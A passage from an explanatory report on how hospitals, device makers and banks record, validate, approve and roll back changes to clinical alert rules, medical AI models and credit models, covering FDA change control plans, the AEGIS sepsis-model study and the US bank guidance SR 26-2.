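| Terminology | RxNorm release of 4 May 2026, installed on 18 May |
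| Model | Supplier's exact version identifier and the settings used |
| Prompt and documents | Prompt version 5; hospital digoxin protocol version 3 |
| Output | Warning displayed at 10:42, with the full text of the advice |
| Reviewer's action | Named doctor overrode the warning at 10:43; reason: potassium given at 08:30 |

The date alone wouldn't identify the terminology version, because on 1 June RxNorm had a newer release that this hospital hadn't installed. The record also has to keep the input as the software received it, because a laboratory may later correct a result. For a loan, the equivalent record would include the applicant's data, the score, the model version, the cut-off and any decision by an employee.

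Version numbers are useful only if the hospital keeps the versions they refer to, because it can't rely on the publishers for all of them. One of RxNorm's history files covers only the changes since the previous month, so a hospital that needs a longer record has to keep each copy. SNOMED International plans to remove more than 374,000 obsolete markers from its main files in January 2027 and put their final state in a separate archive.

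A record of displayed alerts also can't show which alerts were missing, so a patient affected by the amiodarone fault would have had no entry. To find such patients, staff need dated copies of the rule and value set to rerun on old patient data.

Brigham and Women's Hospital had difficulty tracing changes to a rule when it investigated an alert about lead tests for two-year-olds. The alert abruptly began firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Staff were supposed to document every rule change by hand, but their log had no changes to this rule since 2006. Wright and colleagues then found a little-known automatic log that listed several edits, but because of a software fault they could not establish the order or dates of the edits.

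The researchers eventually had old backup tapes restored and found that someone had added conditions about gender and smoking to the rule without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. An estimated 176,708 alerts failed to appear over 850 days. The researchers couldn't tell from the tapes why someone had made the edit, but they suspect that a staff member opened the wrong rule.

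### Why rollback is harder than restoring a file

Rollback works best when a new version is faulty, staff notice the fault quickly, and few records depend on the new version. At the Brigham, a software upgrade meant only to tidy the code caused about 859,000 excess alerts, including reminders to order mammograms for a two-month-old boy. Restoring the previous software is an obvious response to such a fault.

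Restoring an earlier version of the rule would not have fixed the amiodarone alert, because the rule hadn't changed and every earlier version would also have looked for code 40. Restoring the old drug list would have left more than three years of patients with code 7099, which that list didn't contain. Staff had to write a new version of the rule that recognised both codes.

The parts of a system also depend on one another. If a hospital restores last month's value set but keeps this month's terminology, the two may not match for a code that has been split. Restoring everything to last month's versions avoids the mismatch but removes any unrelated safety fixes made since. Before a release, staff therefore need to know which versions work together and what will happen to records created after the change. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends procedures for restricting,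 suspending and withdrawing a tool, which would give the hospital a safe option while it prepares a repair.

### Language models that change without notice

A hospital usually can't keep a copy of a supplier's language model, as it can with its own rules. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers of continuously updated commercial models don't disclose the exact model and sometimes don't provide a detailed version identifier.

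If the supplier changes the model in August but keeps the same name, a hospital that reruns June's digoxin case in December is testing a different model. The new answer doesn't show whether June's advice was good or bad. The hospital also can't test whether the June model would have given different advice if the potassium had been normal.

Patil and colleagues recommend that published studies report the supplier's version name, the exact dates of use and any changes the supplier has disclosed. They also suggest keeping the inputs and outputs where possible, or a fixed sample of outputs. A hospital could do the same. The saved text would show what the doctor read, which may be enough to judge whether the decision was reasonable, but staff couldn't use it to reproduce the model's behaviour.

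A hospital could also ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, or run the same test cases every day to look for unexpected differences. It has more control if it can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and store them with the prompt and software. Even then, the same model may not produce identical text twice, because some settings introduce randomness.

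### Ledgers and ordinary audit logs

Kang and colleagues propose recording every action, message and model output in a cryptographic ledger. The software calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each record. Changing one character produces a different hash, so an auditor can detect an alteration by recalculating the record's hash and comparing it with the one in the ledger. In their example, several hospitals coordinating stroke care share a ledger, so each can check whether the others' records have been altered.

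This offers protection if an administrator might rewrite a log after a patient is harmed, or if a hospital and a supplier disagree about which version was running. An ordinary log may be weaker evidence in such a dispute because the organisation under suspicion controls it.

In the Brigham cases, though, staff had left changes out of one log, and a software fault had damaged the other. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either. A ledger would have preserved the same incomplete or incorrect entries. A ledger that captured every edit automatically could have helped, but so could an ordinary log that worked properly.

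A hash can't be turned back into the original record. Investigators could use the ledger to replay events, as Kang and colleagues expect, only if the hospital had also kept the inputs and every version of the software. Putting the patient data itself on a shared ledger would create a privacy problem, particularly if nobody could later delete it.

For a single hospital or bank, a complete automatic log is a better first investment than a shared ledger. The software should record every rule change, staff who edit rules shouldn't be able to edit the log, and someone should regularly try to reconstruct an old decision from it. If tampering is a concern, the organisation can send a hash of the whole log to an outside body each day, which would expose later changes without putting every message on a shared ledger. A full ledger makes more sense for a network whose members don't want any one member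 to control the record, but Kang and colleagues have not tested whether the benefit is worth the extra cost.

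## When can a medical AI model be updated without new regulatory approval?

A hospital committee can approve changes to the hospital's own alerts. A company that sells AI software as a medical device may also need a regulator's permission to change it. US law treats only some decision-support software as a medical device, and the US rules below apply only to that software.

Many device makers use the FDA's 510(k) route, in which they show that a new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. They must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to what the device is for. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, and their makers generally have to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Under either route, makers can make smaller changes without asking the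 FDA first, but they have to document them.

Under these rules, a company that retrains its model every few months could need a new submission each time. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has already authorised. In December 2024 the FDA published guidance on what to put in a plan, and it reissued the guidance in August 2025. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding.

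### What goes into a plan

In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to retrain its patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms. The first part of its plan, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes it intends to make. It also states whether the software will update itself or people will update it, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague, because nobody could check whether the plan covered a particular update.

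The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release each update (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The company has to set the pass criteria in advance and check that retraining hasn't worsened anything it wasn't meant to change. The FDA also recommends independent test data, generally from different sites than the training data. The release procedure covers monitoring and the conditions for a rollback.

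The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also covers the changes' combined effects, since two updates that are safe separately may not be safe together.

The FDA reviews a company's plan for future changes along with the device. The company can then release a retrained monitor under the plan only if the monitor meets the plan's criteria, and it can't use the plan to add a new prediction. Similarly, the maker of a tool for assessing skin lesions could extend it to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not add heat imaging or offer it directly to patients. Departing from the plan can put the company in breach of device law.

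Brown and Szewczyk add that users should be able to learn from the labelling that the device has a plan and, after each update, what changed. Hospitals need that information for their own version records.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, has already been updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the FDA authorised the plan with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears). The developers also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. They kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning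 and test sets.

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St Louis studied the period from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers weren't using these plans. The researchers called this a missed opportunity, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

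A maker that doesn't intend to change its model doesn't need a plan, so a low figure isn't necessarily a failure. But drift can make an unchanged model less accurate, and a maker without a plan may then need a new submission to correct it. The count also doesn't show how many of the 28 makers have released an update under their plans.

### The European exception

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes to it don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical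 documentation for the first assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. It is unclear whether "retraining on data from new hospitals" would be enough, or whether the provider must name the hospitals and set a pass mark. A medical device must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has no directly equivalent concept of substantial modification. Makers instead manage changes mainly through their own quality systems and through notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 43(4) and still need its notified body to review the update.

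In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) conclude that the EU has no full equivalent of the US plan. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published joint principles for such plans. The principles, which aren't law, call for changes to be clearly defined and verifiable.

### AEGIS: sorting each retrained model

Neither the US guidance nor the AI Act sets a limit on how much accuracy a retrained model may lose. AEGIS is a research system with fixed rules for this decision. Afdideh and colleagues, mostly at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, tested it on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained the model repeatedly and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients, whose data they never used for training.

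The first approved model had a sensitivity of 0.723, which became the fixed reference. AEGIS then applies four rules to each new model, in order:

1. If sensitivity is below 0.65, reject the model.
2. If sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the reference, send the model for clinical review.
3. If 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or the model raises a concern about fairness or explainability, approve it on condition of closer monitoring.
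4. Otherwise, approve it.

The floor of 0.65 comes from published reviews of the early-warning scores that hospitals already use. With a tolerance of 0.015, the second rule sends any model with a sensitivity below 0.708 to review.

AEGIS also tests the approved model already in use on the newest batch of patients. It raises a separate alarm if that model's sensitivity is below 0.65 or has fallen too far below its earlier result, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. This way, a maker can find out about a problem with its current model even when the replacement is fine.

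For the first five updates, Afdideh and colleagues used real patients from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every model. They then designed further batches to trigger particular decisions:

| Update | New data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review |
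| 8 | 100 patients with heavily distorted measurements | 0.697 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted measurements and diagnoses | 0.428 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

Update 6 was more sensitive than any earlier model, but the shift in inputs triggered the third rule. Update 7 was above the 0.65 floor but 0.021 below the reference, so it went to review. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the fall to the second hospital's patients, whose records were still in the training data.

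A reviewer might not find much wrong with the update 7 model. Its specificity rose from 0.933 in the first model to 0.950, and its overall ability to distinguish patients with sepsis was unchanged, which suggests it needed a different cut-off more than a different model. If sepsis was as common in the test group as in the first training set, about 360 of the 4,067 test patients had it, and the 0.021 drop in sensitivity means only seven or eight more missed cases. When Afdideh and colleagues repeatedly resampled the patients, AEGIS reached the same decision only 59% of the time.

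Update 8 was approved even though its sensitivity of 0.697 was 0.026 below the reference, a larger loss than the one that sent update 7 to review. Under the second rule, update 8 should have gone to review too. Afdideh and colleagues say in one place that it passed every check. Elsewhere they attribute its approval to a "gold-standard deferral" connected with the alarm, but the four rules contain no such exception.

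Update 8 was approved on its results with normal patients, which don't show that it would handle the distorted measurements any better than the current model. Approving a replacement faster makes some sense when the current model is failing, but a maker that wants this kind of exception should write it into the plan, so that the regulator can judge it in advance.

At update 10, the new model's sensitivity fell far below the minimum, and the model in use failed on the same corrupted batch. The maker would have no safe replacement for a product in hospitals that might be unsafe. Rolling back to an earlier model might not help if that model also failed on the new data.

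Rejecting the model also doesn't remove the bad data. In this test, AEGIS added each batch to the training data whatever it decided about the model, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have been used to train the next version too. Update 10 illustrates the need for the expert review that AEGIS's general design calls for before new data enter the training set.

### Why small losses can add up

Suppose a maker compares each new sepsis model only with the one before it and allows sensitivity to drop by up to 0.015. If each update lowers sensitivity by 0.014, four updates in a row pass, and sensitivity falls from 0.723 to 0.667. If the maker instead compares each update with the fixed reference of 0.723, the first update passes at 0.709, but the second, at 0.695, goes to review.

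Afdideh and colleagues found the same effect in a second test, using software that outlines brain tumours on scans. They measured how closely its outlines matched those of experts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The score reached 0.742 at update 7 and then declined as they added scans from patients who hadn't yet had surgery. AEGIS allowed no loss in this test and rejected all five later models. The researchers then calculated what would have happened with a tolerance of 0.019:

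| Update | Score | Minimum if the reference moves | Result | Minimum if it stays at 0.742 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | 0.723 | Approve | 0.723 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.714 | 0.704 | Approve | 0.723 | Reject |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.695 | Approve | 0.723 | Reject |
| 11 | 0.707 | 0.687 | Approve | 0.723 | Reject |
| 12 | 0.698 | 0.688 | Approve | 0.723 | Reject |

With a moving reference, every model passes and the total loss is 0.044, more than twice the tolerance. The absolute floor in this test was 0.676, so it wouldn't have stopped the decline either.

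A fixed reference also has a weakness, because it does not account for later improvements. The sepsis model had reached a sensitivity of 0.753 by update 5, but a later model could fall to 0.708, a loss of 0.045, without going to review. A maker could avoid both problems by comparing each new model with the original and with the best version it has approved since.

US law has a similar safeguard for new devices. If a company's 510(k) relies on a predicate with a change control plan, the company must compare its device with the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version. Fibresolve's plan uses the original device's targets for overall accuracy at every update. But it compares subgroup performance with the previous version, so small losses for one group of patients could add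 up over several updates unless the plan also limits the total loss.

### A drift test on two real hospitals

Afdideh and colleagues built the later sepsis batches to trigger AEGIS's rules, so the results show that AEGIS can follow most of them but not how well it detects real changes. To test detection, the researchers used unaltered data from two hospitals. They compared batches of patients with a reference group from the first hospital and calculated a drift score, the share of 34 inputs whose distribution differed significantly. They ran 100 batches of each size from each hospital and counted a score of 0.30 or more as a detection.

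| Patients in batch | Average score, same hospital | Average score, other hospital | Other-hospital batches detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

None of the 100 batches from the first hospital caused a false alarm. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, and the batches were repeated samples from the same patients.

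In batches of 100 patients, the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly, but none was high enough to count as a detection at the 0.30 threshold. The difference between the hospitals was the same at every batch size, but the scores rose with batch size because larger samples make a difference easier to establish. The same threshold could therefore miss a difference at a small clinic that it would detect at a large hospital. A maker would need to set the threshold for the expected batch size or combine batches until it had about 500 patients.

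The score also covers only changes in the inputs. If doctors began treating infections earlier, patients with the same temperature and blood results might become less likely to develop sepsis. The inputs could look normal while the model's predictions became wrong. Someone would have to check which patients developed sepsis to notice the problem. Because AEGIS checks each input separately, it could also miss a change in how two inputs are related.

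Afdideh and colleagues say all their thresholds are illustrative and that a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a formal analysis of possible harm. The sepsis model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it wasn't predicting in advance. AEGIS is a useful worked example of the detail a plan needs, but it hasn't been shown to protect patients.

### What generative AI changes

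A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when to change the device. With generative AI, another firm may make that decision, since the supplier of a language model can change it without notice.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on this and other problems. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. It mostly concerns future products, since no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

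The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a professional's supervision or by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that lists common causes of low potassium would rank low on the first scale. Software that changes a digoxin dose by itself would rank at the top of the first scale and also high on the second, because a dosing error could be fatal.

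Before release, makers would test the device on standard sets of questions, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as with real patient data or in silent mode. After release, US quality rules require makers to verify the device again when they change its design. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may change continuously, or lose accuracy, without any single modification to trigger that check. The FDA's suggestions include repeating the tests regularly, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for signs of decline.

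A device maker would remain responsible for evaluating the finished device even if another company supplied the model. The FDA asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A model supplier could also choose to file information about its model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it with the supplier's permission. Such a filing wouldn't mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports.

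A maker's plan could cover supplier updates if the maker stays on a fixed version of the model and tests each new version before switching. The plan would set pass marks for the switch, as it does for retraining. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available for long enough, which a contract could require.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would rely more on monitoring, which is a weak part of the current system. A review of 943 reports about AI devices, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, concluded that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't an adverse event. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade-off before but has been reluctant to use it, and that it may need new legal powers to enforce monitoring. The trade-off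 would be bad for patients if the FDA couldn't require makers to monitor their devices and act on the results.

Lenz also objects that the FDA doesn't explain how to write a specification for software whose answers vary. Makers normally derive the pass marks for their tests from a specification of what the device should do. For a digoxin assistant, the specification might list facts that every answer must contain and doses the assistant must never recommend, but somebody still has to judge the answers that these rules don't settle.

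The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supports the two scales but says the FDA hasn't explained how to place a product on them. The line between giving information and recommending an action is unclear, so two makers could classify similar products differently. The Chamber also fears the scales could become an unofficial classification system, in which a small difference in wording leads to much heavier requirements. Its members would benefit from lighter requirements, but the complaint about unclear lines is fair. Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, also notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would require at each level of risk.

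The Chamber also objects to the FDA's idea of testing a device's "competency", an approach inspired by medical training. It wants tests of specific tasks, because good results on some tasks don't establish a general ability like a doctor's. Task-specific tests matter for updates too, because a new model could score better overall but worse on the one task a hospital uses it for.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. That month, FDA and MHRA officials discussed their work on rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. Covington expects that guidance to take months or years. The FDA first discussed change control plans in a 2019 paper, authorised the first plans in 2020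 and finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

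## How does a bank approve a change to a credit or risk model?

A US bank can usually approve a change to a lending model itself, without asking a regulator first. Bank examiners may later review how it did so. The main federal guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. Three regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which US banks had used since 2011.

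Suppose a bank's model for personal loans predicted that 600 of 20,000 borrowers (3%) would default within a year, but 900 (4.5%) did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 50. A more likely explanation is that the bank built the model on loans from years of low interest rates, and repayments have since risen.

### Developing the revised model

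The bank first has to decide how much of the model to change. Recalibration raises every borrower's predicted risk without changing their ranking, which is enough if the model still ranks safer borrowers above riskier ones. If higher rates have mainly hurt people with variable-rate mortgages, the ranking is wrong too, and the bank needs to redevelop the model. In the meantime, it can use an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, such as increasing every predicted risk by half.

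Developers then write down what the model is for, choose the data and fit the new version. They can test it out of sample, on loans they didn't use for fitting, or out of time, on loans from a different period. The out-of-time test matters more here because the old model was fitted on low-rate loans and would have passed an out-of-sample test on loans with the same low rates.

### Validation and effective challenge

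Validators, who did not build the model, then look for reasons it might be wrong. They examine its design and data, and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose some of the new data come from months when the bank let customers skip payments without recording them as missed. The model would learn to rate those customers as safe. Testing it on more loans from those months wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a validator who knew about the payment holiday could catch it.

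The regulators call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The critics need the expertise to find the payment-holiday problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. A review does not count as effective challenge if the head of lending can release the model despite the critics' objections.

SR 11-7 covered independence in more detail than SR 26-2 does. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the old guidance covered separate reporting lines, pay and validators' authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure. That could help a bank where only a few people understand its models. But a validator whose bonus depends on a model's launch has a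 reason to accept weak evidence, and the new text addresses such conflicts of interest only briefly.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. The regulators accept that a bank may sometimes have to use one sooner, for example because of an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Our bank might use the revised model only for loans under $5,000 until the validators finish. The guidance sets no deadline for validation, so the bank should set one, or the temporary arrangement could last for years.

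### Materiality and the model inventory

How much checking a model needs depends partly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements raises more concern than other uses. A model that decides $2 billion of lending is material, while one that predicts which customers will open a marketing email probably isn't. The bank may only need to list the email model and watch for changes in its performance or use.

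Regulators also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, its assumptions and problems in its data. A simple model can still need a thorough review if a lot of lending depends on it.

A bank keeps track of all this in a model inventory, a record of the models it is using or developing. SR 26-2 doesn't list the fields, but a useful entry for the loan model would include its owner, version, purpose, data sources, known weaknesses and last validation. It would also list the other models that share its inputs. If the loan model, the credit-card limits and the loss forecast all use the same outside credit score, an error in that score could affect all three, even though each model passed its own validation.

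The regulators don't specify who must give final approval. Many banks use a committee, which can approve the model, send it back or attach conditions. For the loan model, a sensible condition would be a trial run alongside the old model.

### Running the two models side by side

During the trial, the old model keeps making the decisions while the new one scores the same applicants in the background. This resembles a hospital running an alert in silent mode. With 10,000 applications, the invented results might be:

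| | New model approves | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model approves** | 6,100 | 700 |
| **Old model refuses** | 300 | 2,900 |

The models give the same decision for 9,000 people, so the bank should concentrate on the other 1,000. Staff could read a sample of those files to see whether the new decisions make sense. They could also check whether the 700 new refusals mainly affect one group of customers.

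The trial can't yet show which model is more accurate. Most defaults happen months after a loan begins, so a three-month trial would end too soon. The bank will eventually learn how the 700 applicants it lent to repaid, but not how the 300 the old model refused would have.

To get some evidence on the 300, the bank could let the new model decide a random tenth of applications. That would produce only about 30 loans of this kind, and if 10% of them defaulted, the bank would have three defaults to study. It would have to run the experiment longer or accept some uncertainty about these borrowers.

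SR 11-7 discussed comparing both the original model and its adjusted version against actual outcomes. According to Orrick, SR 26-2 no longer covers in detail either this method or the analysis of cases where staff override a model. Banks can still do both, and comparing a revised credit model with the old version probably provides the most useful evidence available.

### Release, and the Equifax error

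On release, the bank moves the model from the developers' computers into the software that handles real applications. That software has to calculate each input exactly as the developers did. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, shows what can happen when live software gets an input wrong.

From 17 March to 6 April 2022, Equifax sent lenders some incorrect credit scores. In August, the company said a coding problem on an old server had miscalculated some inputs, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Most scores did not change, and fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over faults that included this error and the company's handling of credit report disputes.

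The scoring formulas could have been sound, because the fault was in the software that prepared the live inputs. A validator who tested the formulas on correct historical data would have missed it. To catch it, someone would have had to recalculate the inputs from the original credit reports, or score the same people before and after a software change and compare the results. Average scores could have hidden the problem, because most people's scores were right and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

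Lenders could have made a similar check. If a bank compares its existing customers' scores with last month's, a sudden 25-point move with no change in the credit report deserves investigation. In SR 26-2, regulators expect banks to monitor the models and data they buy. But according to Orrick, the new text leaves out the verification of computer code, which SR 11-7 discussed. Neither document applied directly to Equifax, which isn't a bank, but a bank that bases its procedures only on SR 26-2 might omit the check most likely to catch this kind of error.

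Equifax said its initial analysis suggested that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and each lender sets its own cut-off score. As with the old kidney equation, correcting the software did not help people who had already been refused. To help them, a lender would have to find everyone it had scored during those three weeks, get corrected scores and reconsider the affected applications.

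### After release

Monitoring starts with the gap that prompted the change, between predicted and actual defaults. The bank compares the two each month and sets in advance how large a difference should trigger a review. It also watches for changes that could make the model unsuitable, such as a new type of customer. If the bank starts offering the same loans to small businesses, the model may be unreliable for them even if nobody has edited it. The regulators recommend further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

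### How much force SR 26-2 has

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the old guidance, the figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business for its size. Otherwise, the regulators let the smaller bank decide how to manage its own risk.

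Failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not do so. That qualifier is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, in which the regulators keep their power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

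So an examiner shouldn't criticise our bank just because its inventory is incomplete. The examiner could act if the bank had lent heavily based on a model nobody had checked and the bank's losses threatened its safety. In cases between these, such as a weak validation team but no losses yet, an examiner may find it harder to insist on improvements than under SR 11-7.

### Which parts of a loan system are covered?

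The new definition of a model is narrower than the old one. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative AI, as well as agentic AI, which can take actions with limited supervision. It still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults.

A single loan application may pass through software of several kinds:

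| Part of the system | What it does | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Estimates the chance of default from past loans | Yes |
| Income cut-off | Refuses anyone earning less than $20,000 a year | No, if it is a fixed policy with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Language-model summary | Condenses payslips and bank statements for a loan officer | No, because it uses generative AI |

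The boundaries between the table's categories are not always clear. A scorecard may only add up points, but it should count as a model because a statistical model determined how many points each answer earns. If analysts chose the $20,000 cut-off because default rates rise sharply below it, the bank could have trouble arguing that the rule has no basis in statistical theory.

An error in one part can also carry through to the others. Suppose an applicant's payslip shows $900 a week, but the language model extracts it as $900 a month. The applicant's yearly income then appears to be $10,800 instead of $46,800, and the application falls below the cut-off. The scorecard, the only part that SR 26-2 covers, has worked correctly, but the bank would still have to explain the refusal to the applicant.

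A bank could reduce this risk by testing the summary tool on several hundred documents for which staff have already recorded the correct figures. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the bank changes the prompt. If the tool's figures go straight into the scorecard, the scorecard's validators also have reason to examine them, because SR 26-2 does cover the quality of a model's inputs.

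### Why the regulators excluded generative AI

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the Fed's reasons in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance to things it was never meant to cover. She also argued that new and fast-changing technology may need a different approach, and that supervisory guidance shouldn't stop banks from trying it. Orrick also reports industry complaints that supervisors had applied the old guidance too rigidly, especially at small banks.

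The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models poorly but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. Its best point is that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator, but when AI agents work together, one agent's output may be another's input, so an error can spread through several agents without any one owner seeing all of it.

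The article also warns banks not to rely too much on the word "guidance". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. But that law is about sending new rules to Congress, so the conclusion doesn't establish that banks were legally bound to follow SR 11-7. The stronger reason for caution is that examiners are asking about AI anyway. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites a Reuters source who said in June that AI came up in every bank examination. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October regulators were asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents.

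In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three regulators would seek public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate, narrower request, in which the FDIC asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, including how they handle threats from AI.

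### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the US government's adopted term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the software is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

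The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the tier below. Our document summary would probably belong in the second-highest tier as long as a loan officer makes the decision. If the bank later let the language model approve loans by itself, the software would move to the top tier.

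Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, a bank may reassess each use before deployment and again after a material change. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a single validation may not be enough for software whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update. The FDA faces the same problem with language models in medical devices.

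The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also doesn't apply to most US banks, because state agencies supervise about 79% of them. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), those agencies' umbrella group published its own AI guide for examiners in September. Two banks with the same summary tool could therefore face different questions about it depending on who supervises them.

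### Britain and the European Union

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, published its model risk principles as SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They largely match the US guidance, including on model inventories, independent validation and closer control of more important models. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, the shareholders' money a bank must have available to absorb losses.

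Unlike SR 26-2, SS1/23 counts methods that produce qualitative output as models, so a British bank may have to treat the language-model summary as a model. The regulator also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex deterministic rules that have a material effect on decisions. A single income cut-off probably isn't complex enough, but a long chain of lending rules might be. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk management. SS1/23 isn't a law, but it doesn't exempt banks from criticism if they ignore it.

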